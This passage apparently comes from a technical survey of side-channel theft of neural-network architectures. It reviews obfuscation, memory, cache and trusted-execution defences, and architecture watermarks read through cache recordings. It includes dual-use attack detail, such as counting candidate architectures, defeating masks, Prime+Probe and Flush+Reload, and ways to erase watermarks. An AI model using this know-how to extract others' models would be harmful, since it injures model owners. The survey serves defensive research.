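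ObfuNAS had almost no effect on AlphaNet, a large ImageNet network trained so that its smaller sub-networks work without further training. For eight AlphaNet victims, the masks' accuracy ranged from 0.37 points below the victim's to 0.16 points above it, and the masks needed 12 to 39 per cent more computation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's shortcuts make larger versions easy to train. The masks also took their weights from the shared network, so this experiment did not measure the accuracy a thief would get by training them from scratch.

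More generally, making a network larger protects it little because the thief can train around the additions. If the owner adds only layers, channels or wider filters, some choice of weights turns them off, so the thief's network can still compute everything the owner's can. The thief loses accuracy only if training fails to find weights that work as well. An added shortcut, however, has no weights. The owner multiplies it by zero, but a thief who copies it without the multiplier adds the data at full strength. This fits the results for NAS-Bench-101, where added connections alone reduced the thief's accuracy at least as much as the larger designs did and needed no extra computation by the paper's count.

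When Ahmadi and colleagues trained the mask that NeurObfuscator made from VGG-11, its accuracy stayed near 10 per cent for 30 epochs, no better than guessing among ten classes. But their undisguised VGG-11 reached only about 70 per cent, so their training procedure was weak, and a thief with a better one might have trained the mask successfully.

### Pruning the mask or searching from it

The attacker in the ObfuNAS experiments only trains the mask exactly as recovered. The code is public, so a real attacker could suspect a mask and know how the owner made it. Zhou and colleagues report no test in which the attacker removes parts of the mask or uses it to start a new search. Some counting suggests that both attacks could work.

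The masks for victims 1 and 3 from NAS-Bench-101 only add shortcuts, so removing the right connections recovers the victim. A cell in this benchmark has at most nine connections, and the attacker can keep or delete each one, so the victim must be among at most 2^9 = 512 candidates. The attacker could look up the candidates' accuracies in this public benchmark. For a private network of similar size, training all 512 might take about 77 GPU-hours, judging by the 15 GPU-hours needed for 100 networks from NAS-Bench-201.

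For the DARTS space, ObfuNAS widens filters and replaces average pooling and skip connections with convolutions. Each convolution in the disguised network might therefore originally have been the same convolution, a convolution with a smaller filter, a pooling operation or a skip connection. With eight operations in each of two cells, that makes at most 4^16 candidates, or about 4 billion. An attacker couldn't train them all, but this space is more than 200 million times smaller than the original space of 10^18. A method like TE-NAS would start by scoring only 64 single operations.

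A less compute-intensive approach would be to put a learnable multiplier on every connection in the mask and train the network once. DARTS already chooses operations in much the same way. With the multipliers, the thief's network could again turn a shortcut off, and so compute whatever the victim's network can. Whether training would find those settings is an open question.

The zeros might also reveal the disguise. Hardware that skips multiplications by zero would finish an all-zero layer almost instantly. In the MalConv trace that Hong and colleagues recorded, element-by-element multiplication has its own entry, so multiplying a shortcut by zero could leave a similar entry just before the addition.

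### Running the same network on a different schedule

Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, leave the architecture alone and change how the software schedules its work. They measured electromagnetic emissions from an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, that ran an open-source accelerator called VTA. In these recordings, a convolution appears as bursts of spikes with pauses in between. The number of spikes in a burst is

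N = C / (16b)

where C is the number of input channels, b is the number of blocks into which the software divides them, and 16 is the number of channels the chip handles at once. A layer with 256 channels in two blocks gives 8 spikes, and so does a layer with 128 channels in one block. The attacker therefore has to work out the schedule along with the layer.

The standard compiler picks the fastest schedule and reuses it for every identical layer, so once an attacker has identified one layer, its copies take a single guess. The repeated cells of a searched network would have the same weakness. In its balanced mode, NNReArch gives each copy a different schedule. For VGG-19, this raised the number of candidates an attacker would have to compare with the recording by a factor of 2.71, from 62,559 to 169,712, and made the convolutions 3.06 per cent slower.

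That is a small gain for the owner, because at one comparison a second the attack would take 47 hours instead of 17. Luo and colleagues calculated these numbers from an assumed brute-force attack and did not try to reconstruct a network.

NNReArch's secure mode also disguises some layers as others. For example, a convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14×14 map needs as many multiplications as one with 128 and 128 on a 28×28 map. Luo and colleagues report that suitable schedules and a pause of about 0.35 milliseconds in each cycle make the two layers' recordings indistinguishable. Disguising eight of VGG-19's 16 convolutions reduced speed by 15.42 per cent. The researchers expect the attacker's search to become enormous, but give no figure.

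Luo and colleagues' example has a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Two of the eight imitated layers appear to enlarge the feature map, one from 56×56 to 112×112 and the other from 7×7 to 14×14. They expect the attacker to consider only ordinary convolutions with a stride of 1 or 2, which never enlarge a feature map. An attacker who noticed this would know that the two layers were fake and could look for real ones with the same number of multiplications.

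### Software defences since 2024

Researchers seem to have put more effort into protecting models than into testing the protections. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on AI that runs on phones and other local devices. About half of the defence papers concerned intellectual property, but only a quarter of the attack papers did.

*NeuroPlug* (2024), which proposes a defence for accelerator chips, includes one of the few later measurements of NeurObfuscator. It lists a correlation of 0.96 for the memory traffic that NeurObfuscator leaves visible, compared with 0.21 for random traffic. *SparseLock* (2023) describes another defence, DNNCloak, as an extension of NeurObfuscator that also scrambles memory addresses. *NeuroPlug* reports that DNNCloak fails against attackers who use timing or know how the defence works.

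Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. *ObfusBFA* (2025) applies this principle to disguised networks. The attacker may know the whole method but cannot predict where the software will insert its random changes. The defence is meant to stop attackers who sabotage a network by flipping bits in memory, not those who copy its design. If an owner used it to hide an architecture and the changes differed from run to run, an attacker could again compare many recordings and look for what stayed the same.

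Other recent work protects the weights instead of the layers. *MACPruning* (2025) skips some of a network's multiplications while it runs on a small processor, to make the weights harder to recover from electromagnetic emissions. *Double Strike* (January 2026) presents an attack on side-channel defences that rely on approximate computation, which seem to include MACPruning.

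## Defences in hardware and isolated execution

Hardware defences hide some of the signals a network gives off as it runs, whereas software disguises change the network itself. An observer can learn about the network from the memory addresses the chip uses, how much data it moves, how long each step takes, and how much power it draws or radiation it emits. No defence covered below hides all of these signals. Several also protect only the weights, and their designers assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

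### What encryption leaves visible

Many processors can encrypt data before sending them to memory. The memory chip still needs an address to find the data, so ordinary designs send the address unencrypted. Encryption also barely changes the amount of data or the timing.

Suppose a convolution writes 64 channels of 32×32 four-byte numbers. The output takes up 262,144 bytes, whether or not it is encrypted. An attacker recording traffic on the memory bus sees 4,096 writes of 64 bytes each, and later sees another layer read the same addresses. The attacker learns the size of the feature map and which layer uses it without reading any of its values.

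Nivedita Shrivastava and Smruti Sarangi, the designers of *NeuroPlug*, group what such an observer can measure under four headings:

- count, the number of times the chip reads a byte, which indicates how many output channels a layer has, because the layer applies many filters to the same input
- distance, the number of bytes the chip accesses between writing a value and reading it back, which indicates the size of a layer
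- time, which grows with the amount of work
- volume, the total number of bytes a layer reads, which indicates how many input channels it has

Filters are easy to pick out because the chip reads them but never writes to them. Shrivastava and Sarangi know of no fifth measure that an attacker could derive from addresses and times.

### Hiding the addresses

An attacker on the memory bus finds connections by noticing repeated addresses, such as the three reads of A in the four-node cell from the opening section. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), introduced by Goldreich and Ostrovsky, stops the attacker from recognising the repeats.

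A common version stores the data in a tree. Suppose the tree has four leaves, two nodes above them and a root, and the chip has privately recorded that A lies somewhere on the path from the root to leaf 3. To read A, the chip fetches all three nodes on that path. It then assigns A to a new random leaf, say leaf 1, and writes the three nodes back under fresh encryption. The paths to leaves 3 and 1 share only the root, so the chip stores A there. When the pooling needs A, the chip fetches the path to leaf 1 and finds A at the root. The attacker sees two random paths and cannot tell that both reads were for the same data.

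This would defeat the address matching in NASPY and DeepSniffer, but it adds a lot of memory traffic. Even this tiny tree needs six transfers instead of one. According to *SparseLock*, reaching one of N addresses takes at least log N accesses, or about 20 for a million addresses. Hu and colleagues say it can use up to ten times the memory bandwidth, which they consider impractical for GPUs, whose speed depends on bandwidth.

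ORAM alone also doesn't hide how many accesses a layer makes. *TENNOR* (2026), which applies oblivious methods to neural networks, defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as input length and fixed parameters. An ordinary convolutional network already meets that definition if its architecture counts as public, because it performs the same operations on every image. An owner who wants to hide the architecture must also treat the layer sizes as secret and pad the layers until their memory traffic looks alike, which adds to ORAM's overhead.

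Hu and colleagues suggest an alternative with less overhead, in which the chip writes and rereads dummy data to imitate connections that do not exist. DNNCloak, mentioned in the previous section, does something similar. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that some of DNNCloak's dummy values never change from one write to the next. An attacker can see this even in encrypted data if the chip encrypts both copies with the same key.

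### Separating customers on shared machines

A cloud provider can give each virtual machine its own copy of the library code by switching off page deduplication. Flush+Reload then fails, which stops DeepRecon, the rule-based attack by Hong and colleagues, the published version of NASPY's cache attack, and the Flush+Reload version of Cache Telepathy. The extra copies use more memory. Containers, which run on a common operating system, can still share library files loaded from the same image, so the provider has to separate those files as well.

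The other version of Cache Telepathy uses Prime+Probe and needs no shared code. The attacker must find addresses that compete with the victim's code for the same small group of cache slots. An ordinary cache assigns each address to a group by a fixed rule. A randomised cache uses a secret key that changes regularly, so the attacker has to keep searching for competing addresses. In *CEASER* (2018), Moinuddin Qureshi simulated such a cache and found a slowdown of about 1 per cent. Other researchers soon found faster ways to search, so the cache must change keys more often or use a more complex design.

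A randomised cache doesn't necessarily stop Flush+Reload. Attacker and victim use the same address for shared code, and a cache with a single key maps that address to the same cache location for both. Nobody appears to have tested a randomised cache against an attack on a neural network.

Prime+Probe is a realistic threat in a commercial cloud. Zhao, Morrison, Fletcher and Torrellas (2024) used it in Google Cloud Run to recover most of the secret bits used to create another container's digital signatures. A signature program is a different target from a neural network, but an attacker stealing a neural architecture would also have to find the victim's activity amid the noise of other customers' programs.

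Renting a whole machine stops both kinds of cache attack because other customers can't run programs on the same processor. It also stops attacks through a shared GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one called Leaky DNN, which infers layer sizes from delays when a GPU switches between customers' jobs. However, the network's owner has to pay for the machine even when the network is idle.

A private GPU in a shared machine gives less protection. *NVBleed* (2025) concerns side channels over the links between Nvidia GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns one through the host computer's memory. Neither kind of separation protects against the data centre's operator or someone with physical access to the device.

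### Hiding volume and time

*NeuroPlug* is a design for accelerator chips that run neural networks on local devices. It assumes an attacker who can read every address on the memory bus, time every access and run the network as often as they like, but cannot read the encrypted data.

Earlier defences add noise to the layer size that an attacker observes, and Shrivastava and Sarangi show how to remove it. One earlier design hid 1,568 real writes among 784 dummy ones, but the next layer never read the dummies, so an attacker could discard them. Against another kind of defence, they averaged the noisy size of VGG-16's first layer over many runs and then subtracted the average noise of 22,400. That average was a constant built into the design, which a malicious insider could leak. They claim to have broken six earlier defences with at most 60,000 runs each, which they estimate would take 8 to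 10 hours on a real chip.

In NeuroPlug, the attacker observes

Y = CX + N

where C is the fraction to which the chip compresses the data. Suppose the attacker observes 12 units and knows that 2 are noise. Without compression, the layer must have 10 units. With compression, it could have 20 units at half their size or 40 at a quarter. The chip does not need to invent C at random, because C depends on how well each layer's data compress. An attacker can estimate it from similar networks, but the ones that Shrivastava and Sarangi examined compressed by factors of anywhere from 1.5 to 40.

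The chip divides each feature map into tiles, arranges them in a line, compresses them and packs them into bins of 60 kilobytes. It always reads or writes a whole bin and takes the same time for each, whatever it contains. Some space in the bins stays empty, which supplies the noise, N. The noise settings are part of the encrypted model, so an owner can replace them if they leak. Skip connections remain partly visible because the chip has to reread an earlier layer's output. This reveals that a skip connection exists, but its starting point is harder to find because the boundaries between layers are hidden.

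Shrivastava and Sarangi tested the design in simulation on three hand-designed networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For VGG-16, they estimate that an attacker would face about 10^70 candidates, compared with 10^26 if the chip added noise without compression. That is a factor of 10^44, although the paper's introduction gives roughly 10^70. For ResNet-18, they estimate 10^196 candidates.

These numbers would not apply to a victim network from a public search space. An attacker who knows a network came from the DARTS space starts with about 10^18 candidates, and the fixed layout of the cells determines many of the layer sizes, so even a small leak could be useful. The table gives two measures of how strongly the visible memory traffic is related to the secret, and lower values are better for the owner. Mutual information also detects relationships that correlation misses.

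| | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 | 0.898 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.243 | 0.436 |
| Random traffic | 0.211 | 0.234 |

NeuroPlug leaks far less than the older defences. But the mutual information of its traffic is almost twice that of random traffic, so the claim that the two are statistically very similar is too strong.

The researchers also trained the nine best architectures that an attacker could guess. These reached only 10 to 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what the researchers expect from a randomly generated network. But the 214 random DARTS networks that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 97 per cent. An attacker who knows a good search space can therefore reach much higher accuracy than in this test, even without observing the victim.

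DNNCloak is 15.48 per cent slower than NeuroPlug in the simulations. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe NeuroPlug's slowdown relative to an unprotected chip only as minimal. That comparison understates how much the protection slows the chip, because NeuroPlug also includes compression, which speeds it up. In the same simulations, a chip with compression and no protection ran 2.52 times as fast as one with neither. An owner who already has compression hardware would therefore lose more than half of the chip's speed by hiding the architecture. The added circuits take up about 1.6 square millimetres, or 29 per cent of the area of the accelerator used for comparison.

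### Power and radiation

NeuroPlug's threat model excludes power, heat and electromagnetic emissions, and most defences against those signals protect weights. Masking, for instance, splits each secret number into random parts that add up to it, so no single measurement depends on the number itself. But the chip still runs the same layers in the same order. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey that found masking too demanding for the microcontrollers in very small devices.

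Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, protect weights on Google's Edge TPU, the chip three of them had attacked in *TPUXtract*. They train several versions of each layer's weights so that any combination works, and choose one version of each layer at random for every image. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. An attacker who averages many recordings therefore mixes signals from different weights.

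The Edge TPU cannot select between sets of convolution weights while it runs, so the software runs the convolution with every set, multiplies the wanted output by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the results. This needs no hardware changes but requires a lot of extra computation.

To measure the leak, the researchers compared recordings of one fixed input with recordings of random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

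Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of recordings, for the fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. By convention, a t-score above 4.5 indicates a leak. Switching between weights increases the variance and so lowers the score.

In a small two-layer network for handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score only fell from 155 to 152, because the signal there depends mostly on the input. With eight versions trained to be as different as possible, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, though the peak was slightly above it. However, the eight-version test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so the peak would probably have been about 10 with 100,000.

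The researchers also tested EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, which Google designed with automated search. They protected its first two layers with three versions each, which reduced their peak scores by 71 and 49 per cent. Accuracy fell from 87.4 to 87.1 per cent, and the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds.

Kurian and colleagues provide a rare test of a hardware-level defence on a searched network, but the defence doesn't protect the architecture. They assume that the attacker already knows the layer settings. To line up their recordings, they located the individual layers with methods from earlier work on extracting those settings. A protected layer looks like several convolutions, which might briefly confuse an attacker, but anyone who knows how the defence works can merge them again.

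*Double Strike*, by Lorenzo Casalino and colleagues, also concerns weights. It attacks MACPruning, a defence that randomly skips multiplications for unimportant pixels in a network's first layer. The skipping changes when each weight is used from one run to the next, which makes recordings hard to line up.

Casalino and colleagues noticed that the program has to check whether each pixel is important and then whether to skip it. Each outcome follows a different path through the code and leaves a power trace of a different length and shape. The attacker learns these shapes, labels every step in a recording, removes the unimportant steps and joins the rest, after which an ordinary power attack works again. The researchers targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in a small network on a microcontroller and recovered 96 per cent of the important ones.

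The researchers wrote their own version of MACPruning because the original code had not been released, so the original may differ in detail. They also outline an attack on a version without the branches that leak information, which relies on the program never skipping important pixels. As in the Edge TPU study, the attacker already knows the architecture, from public information or an earlier attack.

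### What trusted execution promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep a program's data hidden even from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines by encrypting their memory and blocking the host's software from accessing it. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a report on its own state, which the model's owner can inspect to check the protection before sending the key that decrypts the model.

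Nvidia extended isolated execution to GPUs with its H100 chip. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, the company promises a hardware boundary around each customer's virtual machine that protects it even from the infrastructure provider. It also promises on its developer site to keep AI models confidential.

A confidential GPU still has to exchange data with the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the processor can place encrypted data in a buffer that anyone on the system can read. The GPU then copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. If all the hardware supports it, the two chips can instead encrypt the link directly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs, but its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

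According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), encrypting the bus traffic between the CPU and GPU makes it harder to reconstruct a network from that traffic, though the paper doesn't claim that it becomes impossible. An observer can no longer read the commands but may still see their timing and the size of each transfer. Feature maps usually stay in the GPU's own memory, so this traffic should reveal less than the internal traffic that DeepSniffer requires. No published attack appears to have recovered an architecture from the encrypted traffic.

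Nvidia's H100 disables all performance counters in hardware when it runs in confidential mode, according to an article in ACM Queue. This should close one side channel, the profiler totals that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used to recognise networks. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but the attestation report shows when that mode is in use.

The makers do not promise protection against other side channels. According to AMD's 2020 white paper, SEV-SNP does not specifically prevent side-channel attacks on structures inside the processor, such as caches. Architecture recovery is a detailed form of fingerprinting, in which an attacker works out what a virtual machine is running from its access patterns, and SEV-SNP offers no protection against this either.

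For Nvidia's GPUs, Gu and colleagues list sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory, as out of scope. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers an antenna near the card. Outsiders have trouble checking such details because most of the system is proprietary. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how it works from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments on an H100.

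### Attacks on trusted execution

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server and its DDR5 memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000. Intel (2025) explains that when a memory location has only a few likely values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches the encrypted values to the original ones. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including the secret keys that sign attestation reports.

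The attack also affected Nvidia's GPUs, because their protection relies on a confidential virtual machine on the processor. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that it "also breaks GPU attestation". An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge a report that makes an unprotected machine look protected. If a network's owner trusted the report and sent the model's decryption key, the attacker could read the architecture and weights without needing a side channel.

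TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so the threat comes from a dishonest operator or employee, not another customer. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel also considers them out of scope. The researchers did not try to reconstruct a network from the bus traffic, but their device is a cheap, working version of the bus recorder that Lou and colleagues assumed for NASPY.

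Trusted environments can also leak weights without physical access. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering weights through controlled channels, in which the operating system tracks which memory pages a protected program uses. *TENNOR* lists three ways memory access can leak information about a protected program: accesses inside the environment, accesses to encrypted memory outside it, and competition for shared parts of the processor. ORAM addresses leaks from memory accesses, but competition for shared hardware needs a separate defence.

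Some designs keep only a small part of the work in a trusted environment and send the rest to an ordinary GPU. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) mixes a network's filters with decoys, runs them all on the GPU and recovers the true result inside the trusted environment. The paper lists the layer layout among the things to protect, but it assumes the attacker already knows the architecture, so its experiments concern weights. It also assumes that the trusted environment is perfectly secure, which TEE.fail makes harder to accept. The abstract claims 16 per cent less overhead than comparable schemes, but the number still has a note beside it to fill in the actual value.

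Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing added less than 10 per cent overhead to most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 generation. The main sources of overhead are encrypting transfers and starting each kernel, so the overhead could be higher for a network with many small operations. Searched cells often have many such operations, but no one appears to have measured the overhead for them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) extends such measurements to eight newer B200 GPUs but does not test whether the protection holds.

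### Comparing the measures

The right measure depends on where the attacker stands. The table omits MACPruning, since *Double Strike* describes a way around it.

| Measure | Attacker's position | Signal hidden | Overhead | Tested on a searched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of library code | Same machine | Use of shared code (Flush+Reload) | Extra memory | No known test |
| Randomised cache | Same machine | Which part of the cache the victim uses (Prime+Probe) | About 1% in one simulation | No known test |
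| Private machine | Same machine | All signals from shared hardware | Rent for the whole machine | No known test |
| Oblivious RAM | Memory bus or host | Which addresses repeat | Up to 10 times the bandwidth | No known test |
| NeuroPlug | Memory bus | Count, distance, time and volume, in part | 29% more chip area; "minimal" slowdown | No |
| Confidential GPU | Host or link to the GPU | Contents of data and commands; performance counters | Under 10% for typical language-model queries | No known test |
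| Random weight versions on the Edge TPU | Probe near the chip | Weights, in part, but not the architecture | 3.2 times the running time on EfficientNet | Yes, for weights only |

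## Watermarked architectures as proof of ownership

A thief who runs a stolen architecture leaks it through side channels, just as the owner did. In 2021, a year before NASPY, Lou and three colleagues proposed in *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* that owners use this leak to prove theft. The owner builds a secret pattern, or watermark, into the architecture and later looks for it in a recording of cache activity made while the suspect network runs.

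Earlier methods put the watermark in a neural network's weights. A thief can damage that watermark by training the network further, and a thief who copies only the architecture and trains new weights never takes it. A watermark in the architecture should survive in both cases.

### Choosing a pattern and searching around it

The researchers use cells like those of DARTS, with two inputs, four nodes and eight operations. Each operation is one of seven kinds: skip connections, separable convolutions and dilated separable convolutions in two sizes each, average pooling and max pooling.

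The owner's program first picks a path of four edges through the cell and gives each edge a random operation. In the paper's example, the normal cell has this pattern:

- from a cell input to node 1, 3×3 average pooling
- from node 1 to node 2, a 5×5 separable convolution
- from node 2 to node 3, a 3×3 dilated separable convolution
- from node 3 to node 4, a 3×3 separable convolution

The reduction cell has its own pattern, which consists of a 3×3 dilated separable convolution, two 3×3 separable convolutions and a skip connection. Every copy of a cell has the same pattern. The edges form a path, so each operation needs the result of the one before it, and a thief cannot hide the pattern by reordering the operations.

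GDAS, an ordinary search program, then chooses the other four operations and their connections. Without a watermark, there are 180 ways to connect a cell and 7^8 ways to assign its operations, which gives about a billion possible cells. Fixing the path reduces this to 24 × 7^4 = 57,624. For the two cells together, the number of designs falls from about 10^18 to 3.3 billion.

The smaller choice reduces accuracy only slightly. The table gives the worst reported watermarked result for each dataset. Each CIFAR figure is an average of five experiments, while each ImageNet figure comes from one network.

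| Dataset | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Accuracy with watermark (%) | Operations fixed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.53 | 96.16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.07 | 80.35 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 73.97 | 72.73 | 4 |

The researchers describe the ImageNet accuracies as roughly the same, but accuracy drops by 1.24 percentage points with the four fixed operations they recommend.

The small loss on CIFAR-10 fits Yang and colleagues' results for random networks, and it weakens the case for watermarking these networks. If an owner can fix half of each cell at random and lose almost nothing, a competitor can probably find an equally good cell by running a search, which took about five GPU-hours in this study.

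### Reading the pattern from a suspect

To check a suspect network, the owner records its matrix multiplications with Flush+Reload. Long pauses in the recording separate the cells. For the network in the example, the recording should show three groups of six similar cells, with a different cell between groups.

The owner then uses rules to identify the operations in each cell, whereas NASPY later used a trained model. A separable convolution appears as two runs of small multiplications, and a dilated convolution appears as one. Pooling lengthens the pause between multiplications to about 1.5 times the usual length. A 5×5 filter takes noticeably longer than a 3×3 filter.

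Finally, the owner looks for the four secret operations in the right order and ignores any other operations in the cell. The suspect model counts as a copy if both kinds of cell contain their patterns.

*Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* illustrates the reading with the first normal cell of one network and gives no success rate over repeated recordings. The researchers also added up to 30 per cent noise to the time intervals and report that they could still extract the operations "with high fidelity", but they do not quantify this.

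NASPY's error rates give a rough idea of how reliable the reading might be. If the owner had a 3 per cent chance of misreading each of the eight secret operations, they would read both patterns correctly 78 per cent of the time. With NASPY's 11.5 per cent error rate under noise, this would fall to 38 per cent. The owner could improve these figures by comparing the 18 copies of the normal cell.

The skip connection in the example is a bigger problem, because the researchers acknowledge that they cannot detect one directly. The longer pause that Yan and colleagues used to find shortcuts does not help either, since every node in these cells performs an addition.

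### How often an unrelated network would match

The researchers estimate the chance that an honest developer's cell contains the pattern as

P = C(2B, n) × (1/|O|)^n

where B is the number of nodes, n is the number of secret operations and |O| is the number of operations to choose from. With four nodes, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight operations in a cell. If each operation is equally likely, any four of them match the pattern with a probability of 1/|O|^4. The paper gives the result as 1.7 per cent per cell, or about 0.03 per cent for both cells together.

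The 1.7 per cent figure corresponds to 70/8^4, but the search space in the experiments has seven operations, not eight. With seven, the formula gives 70/7^4 = 2.9 per cent per cell and 0.085 per cent for both cells.

However, the formula also counts some cells more than once, because a pattern can occur in a cell in several ways. An exact count is possible. The number of eight-operation sequences that contain a given pattern is the same for every pattern, so it is enough to count the easiest case, in which the pattern is one operation four times over. A sequence contains that pattern if it has at least four copies of the operation:

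Σ C(8, j) × 6^(8−j), for j from 4 to 8, = 103,873

That is 1.8 per cent of the 7^8 = 5,764,801 possible sequences. For both cells, the chance is 0.032 per cent, or about one in 3,100. The two errors almost cancel out, so the published estimate is about right under its own assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the owner can read every operation. The last two rows of the table give the chance of a match when the owner cannot, calculated by the same exact method.

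| Calculation | Normal cell | Reduction cell | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's formula, eight operations | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Paper's formula, seven operations | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.085% |
| Exact count, seven operations | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.032% |
| Exact count, skip connection unreadable | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.17% |
| Exact count, filter widths and type of pooling also unreadable | 17% | 41% | 7% |

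In the last row, one unrelated network in 14 would match, which would be weak evidence of theft.

Real searches also do not choose operations with equal probability. When the researchers ran GDAS 100 times with different random seeds, most edges had a preferred operation, and some operations never appeared on certain edges. None of the results matched their watermark, which is reassuring, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a rate of 0.03 per cent. Even a true rate of 1 per cent would produce no matches about 37 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that owners could use the preferences to choose a more unusual pattern. But a search may avoid an operation because it works badly on that edge, so an unusual pattern might reduce accuracy more than a random one.

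### What the watermark survives

The pattern survived all four versions of further training that the researchers tried, since none of them changes the layers. Setting 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the weights to zero shortened the recording but did not change the order of events, because the matrix library still multiplies the zeros. Reducing every weight to one of two values made the network about 20 times faster but left the pattern visible.

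The researchers also disguised the network by changing the order of some operations, adding an unused convolution and inserting a useless cell. The owner's check ignores extra operations and cells, so these changes did not remove the watermark either.

Removing operations is more effective. The researchers deleted one to four of the secret operations from the normal cell and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 96.53 per cent before the deletions.

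| Secret operations removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (four separate tests) | 89.34, 93.38, 78.71 and 55.62 |
| 2 (average) | 54.89 |
| 3 (average) | 44.52 |
| 4 (average) | 37.66 |

They conclude that removing the watermark this way is impractical, citing the drop in accuracy to 55.62 per cent. But one of the four single deletions lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, and losing a single operation is normally enough to make the check fail. They also report no retraining after the deletions, though retraining would probably have recovered some of the accuracy. They argue that the thief lacks the data to retrain, but elsewhere they assume that the thief can fine-tune the stolen network, which also takes data.

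They also argue that the thief does not know which operations are secret. If four of a cell's eight operations are secret, a thief who deletes one at random has an even chance of deleting a secret one.

### Ways to erase it

All the disguises in these tests add or reorder operations. A thief could instead replace existing operations with equivalents, using function-preserving transformations like those described earlier. Adding a border of zeros to a 3×3 filter makes it a 5×5 filter with the same output, so the 3×3 separable convolution in the paper's example would no longer match the key. The thief would not need to retrain the model. With the example's 33 channels, this change increases the multiplications per position by 38 per cent, from 1,386 to 1,914.

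An owner could respond by ignoring filter widths, but the check would then match many more networks that were not stolen. It might also still miss the stolen one, because the thief can replace average pooling with a convolution that does the same averaging, which would remove the long pause that indicates pooling. The paper does not test either change.

The thief can also rewire the cell, but this alone does not erase the watermark, because the owner checks only the order of the operations, not their connections. A thief who rebuilt a cell from a cache recording and guessed the connections would probably keep the recorded order, and therefore the watermark. But if the rewiring leaves the secret operations independent of one another, the thief can run them in any order. A random order of four different operations has only a one in 24 chance of matching the watermark.

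Rewiring the network requires retraining it, which took about 11 GPU-hours for CIFAR in this study. In the later NASPY tests, random connections lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only a quarter of a point on average. That result undermines the earlier claim that a thief would need "large amounts of resources and effort" to erase the watermark.

The researchers generally reply that a thief who rewires the architecture this much has produced a new one, which the law would treat as the thief's own. They cite no law for this. The EU's trade-secret directive, for example, also covers goods whose design significantly benefits from a stolen secret, so a rewired copy could still infringe, although the owner could no longer use the watermark as evidence.

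### Who can make the recording

The owner has to run a program on the same machine as the suspect network. This is realistic if the thief sells the network as software, because the owner can buy a copy and run it on their own machine. In the researchers' scenario, the thief ships the network inside a trusted execution environment so that buyers cannot inspect it, but the owner controls the host machine and can switch off other programs to reduce noise.

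Their experiments do not cover that case. They ran an ordinary PyTorch program on a workstation and mention no trusted environment. Flush+Reload needs shared library code, and an enclave created with Intel's SGX, one of the technologies they name, does not share its memory with outside programs. The owner would have to use another technique, such as Prime+Probe. The researchers say other techniques would work but report no test of one.

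If the thief offers the network as an online service, the owner must first get onto the thief's server and faces the same difficulties as any co-located attacker. The owner would also be covertly observing someone else's program, as the thief may have done. The researchers call the use of side channels on trusted environments "legitimately allowed", but the work they cite concerns security monitoring, and a court might view an uninvited recording on a rented server differently.

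Measures that prevent a thief from recovering an architecture also prevent an owner from detecting the watermark in a stolen copy. If the thief runs the copy on a rented private machine, the owner has nowhere to run the program that records cache activity. Running the network on a GPU would also defeat the cache recording, and the researchers leave other side channels to future work.

### Later watermarks and the courts

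Zhao, Yao and colleagues proposed another architecture watermark later in 2021. They removed a different share of the channels from each layer and encoded the owner's message in those shares. The owner reads the message directly from the suspect model's architecture, which requires access to the model. Most other watermarks are still placed in a network's weights or in its outputs for special inputs, and no later scheme appears to use a side channel to read an architecture watermark.

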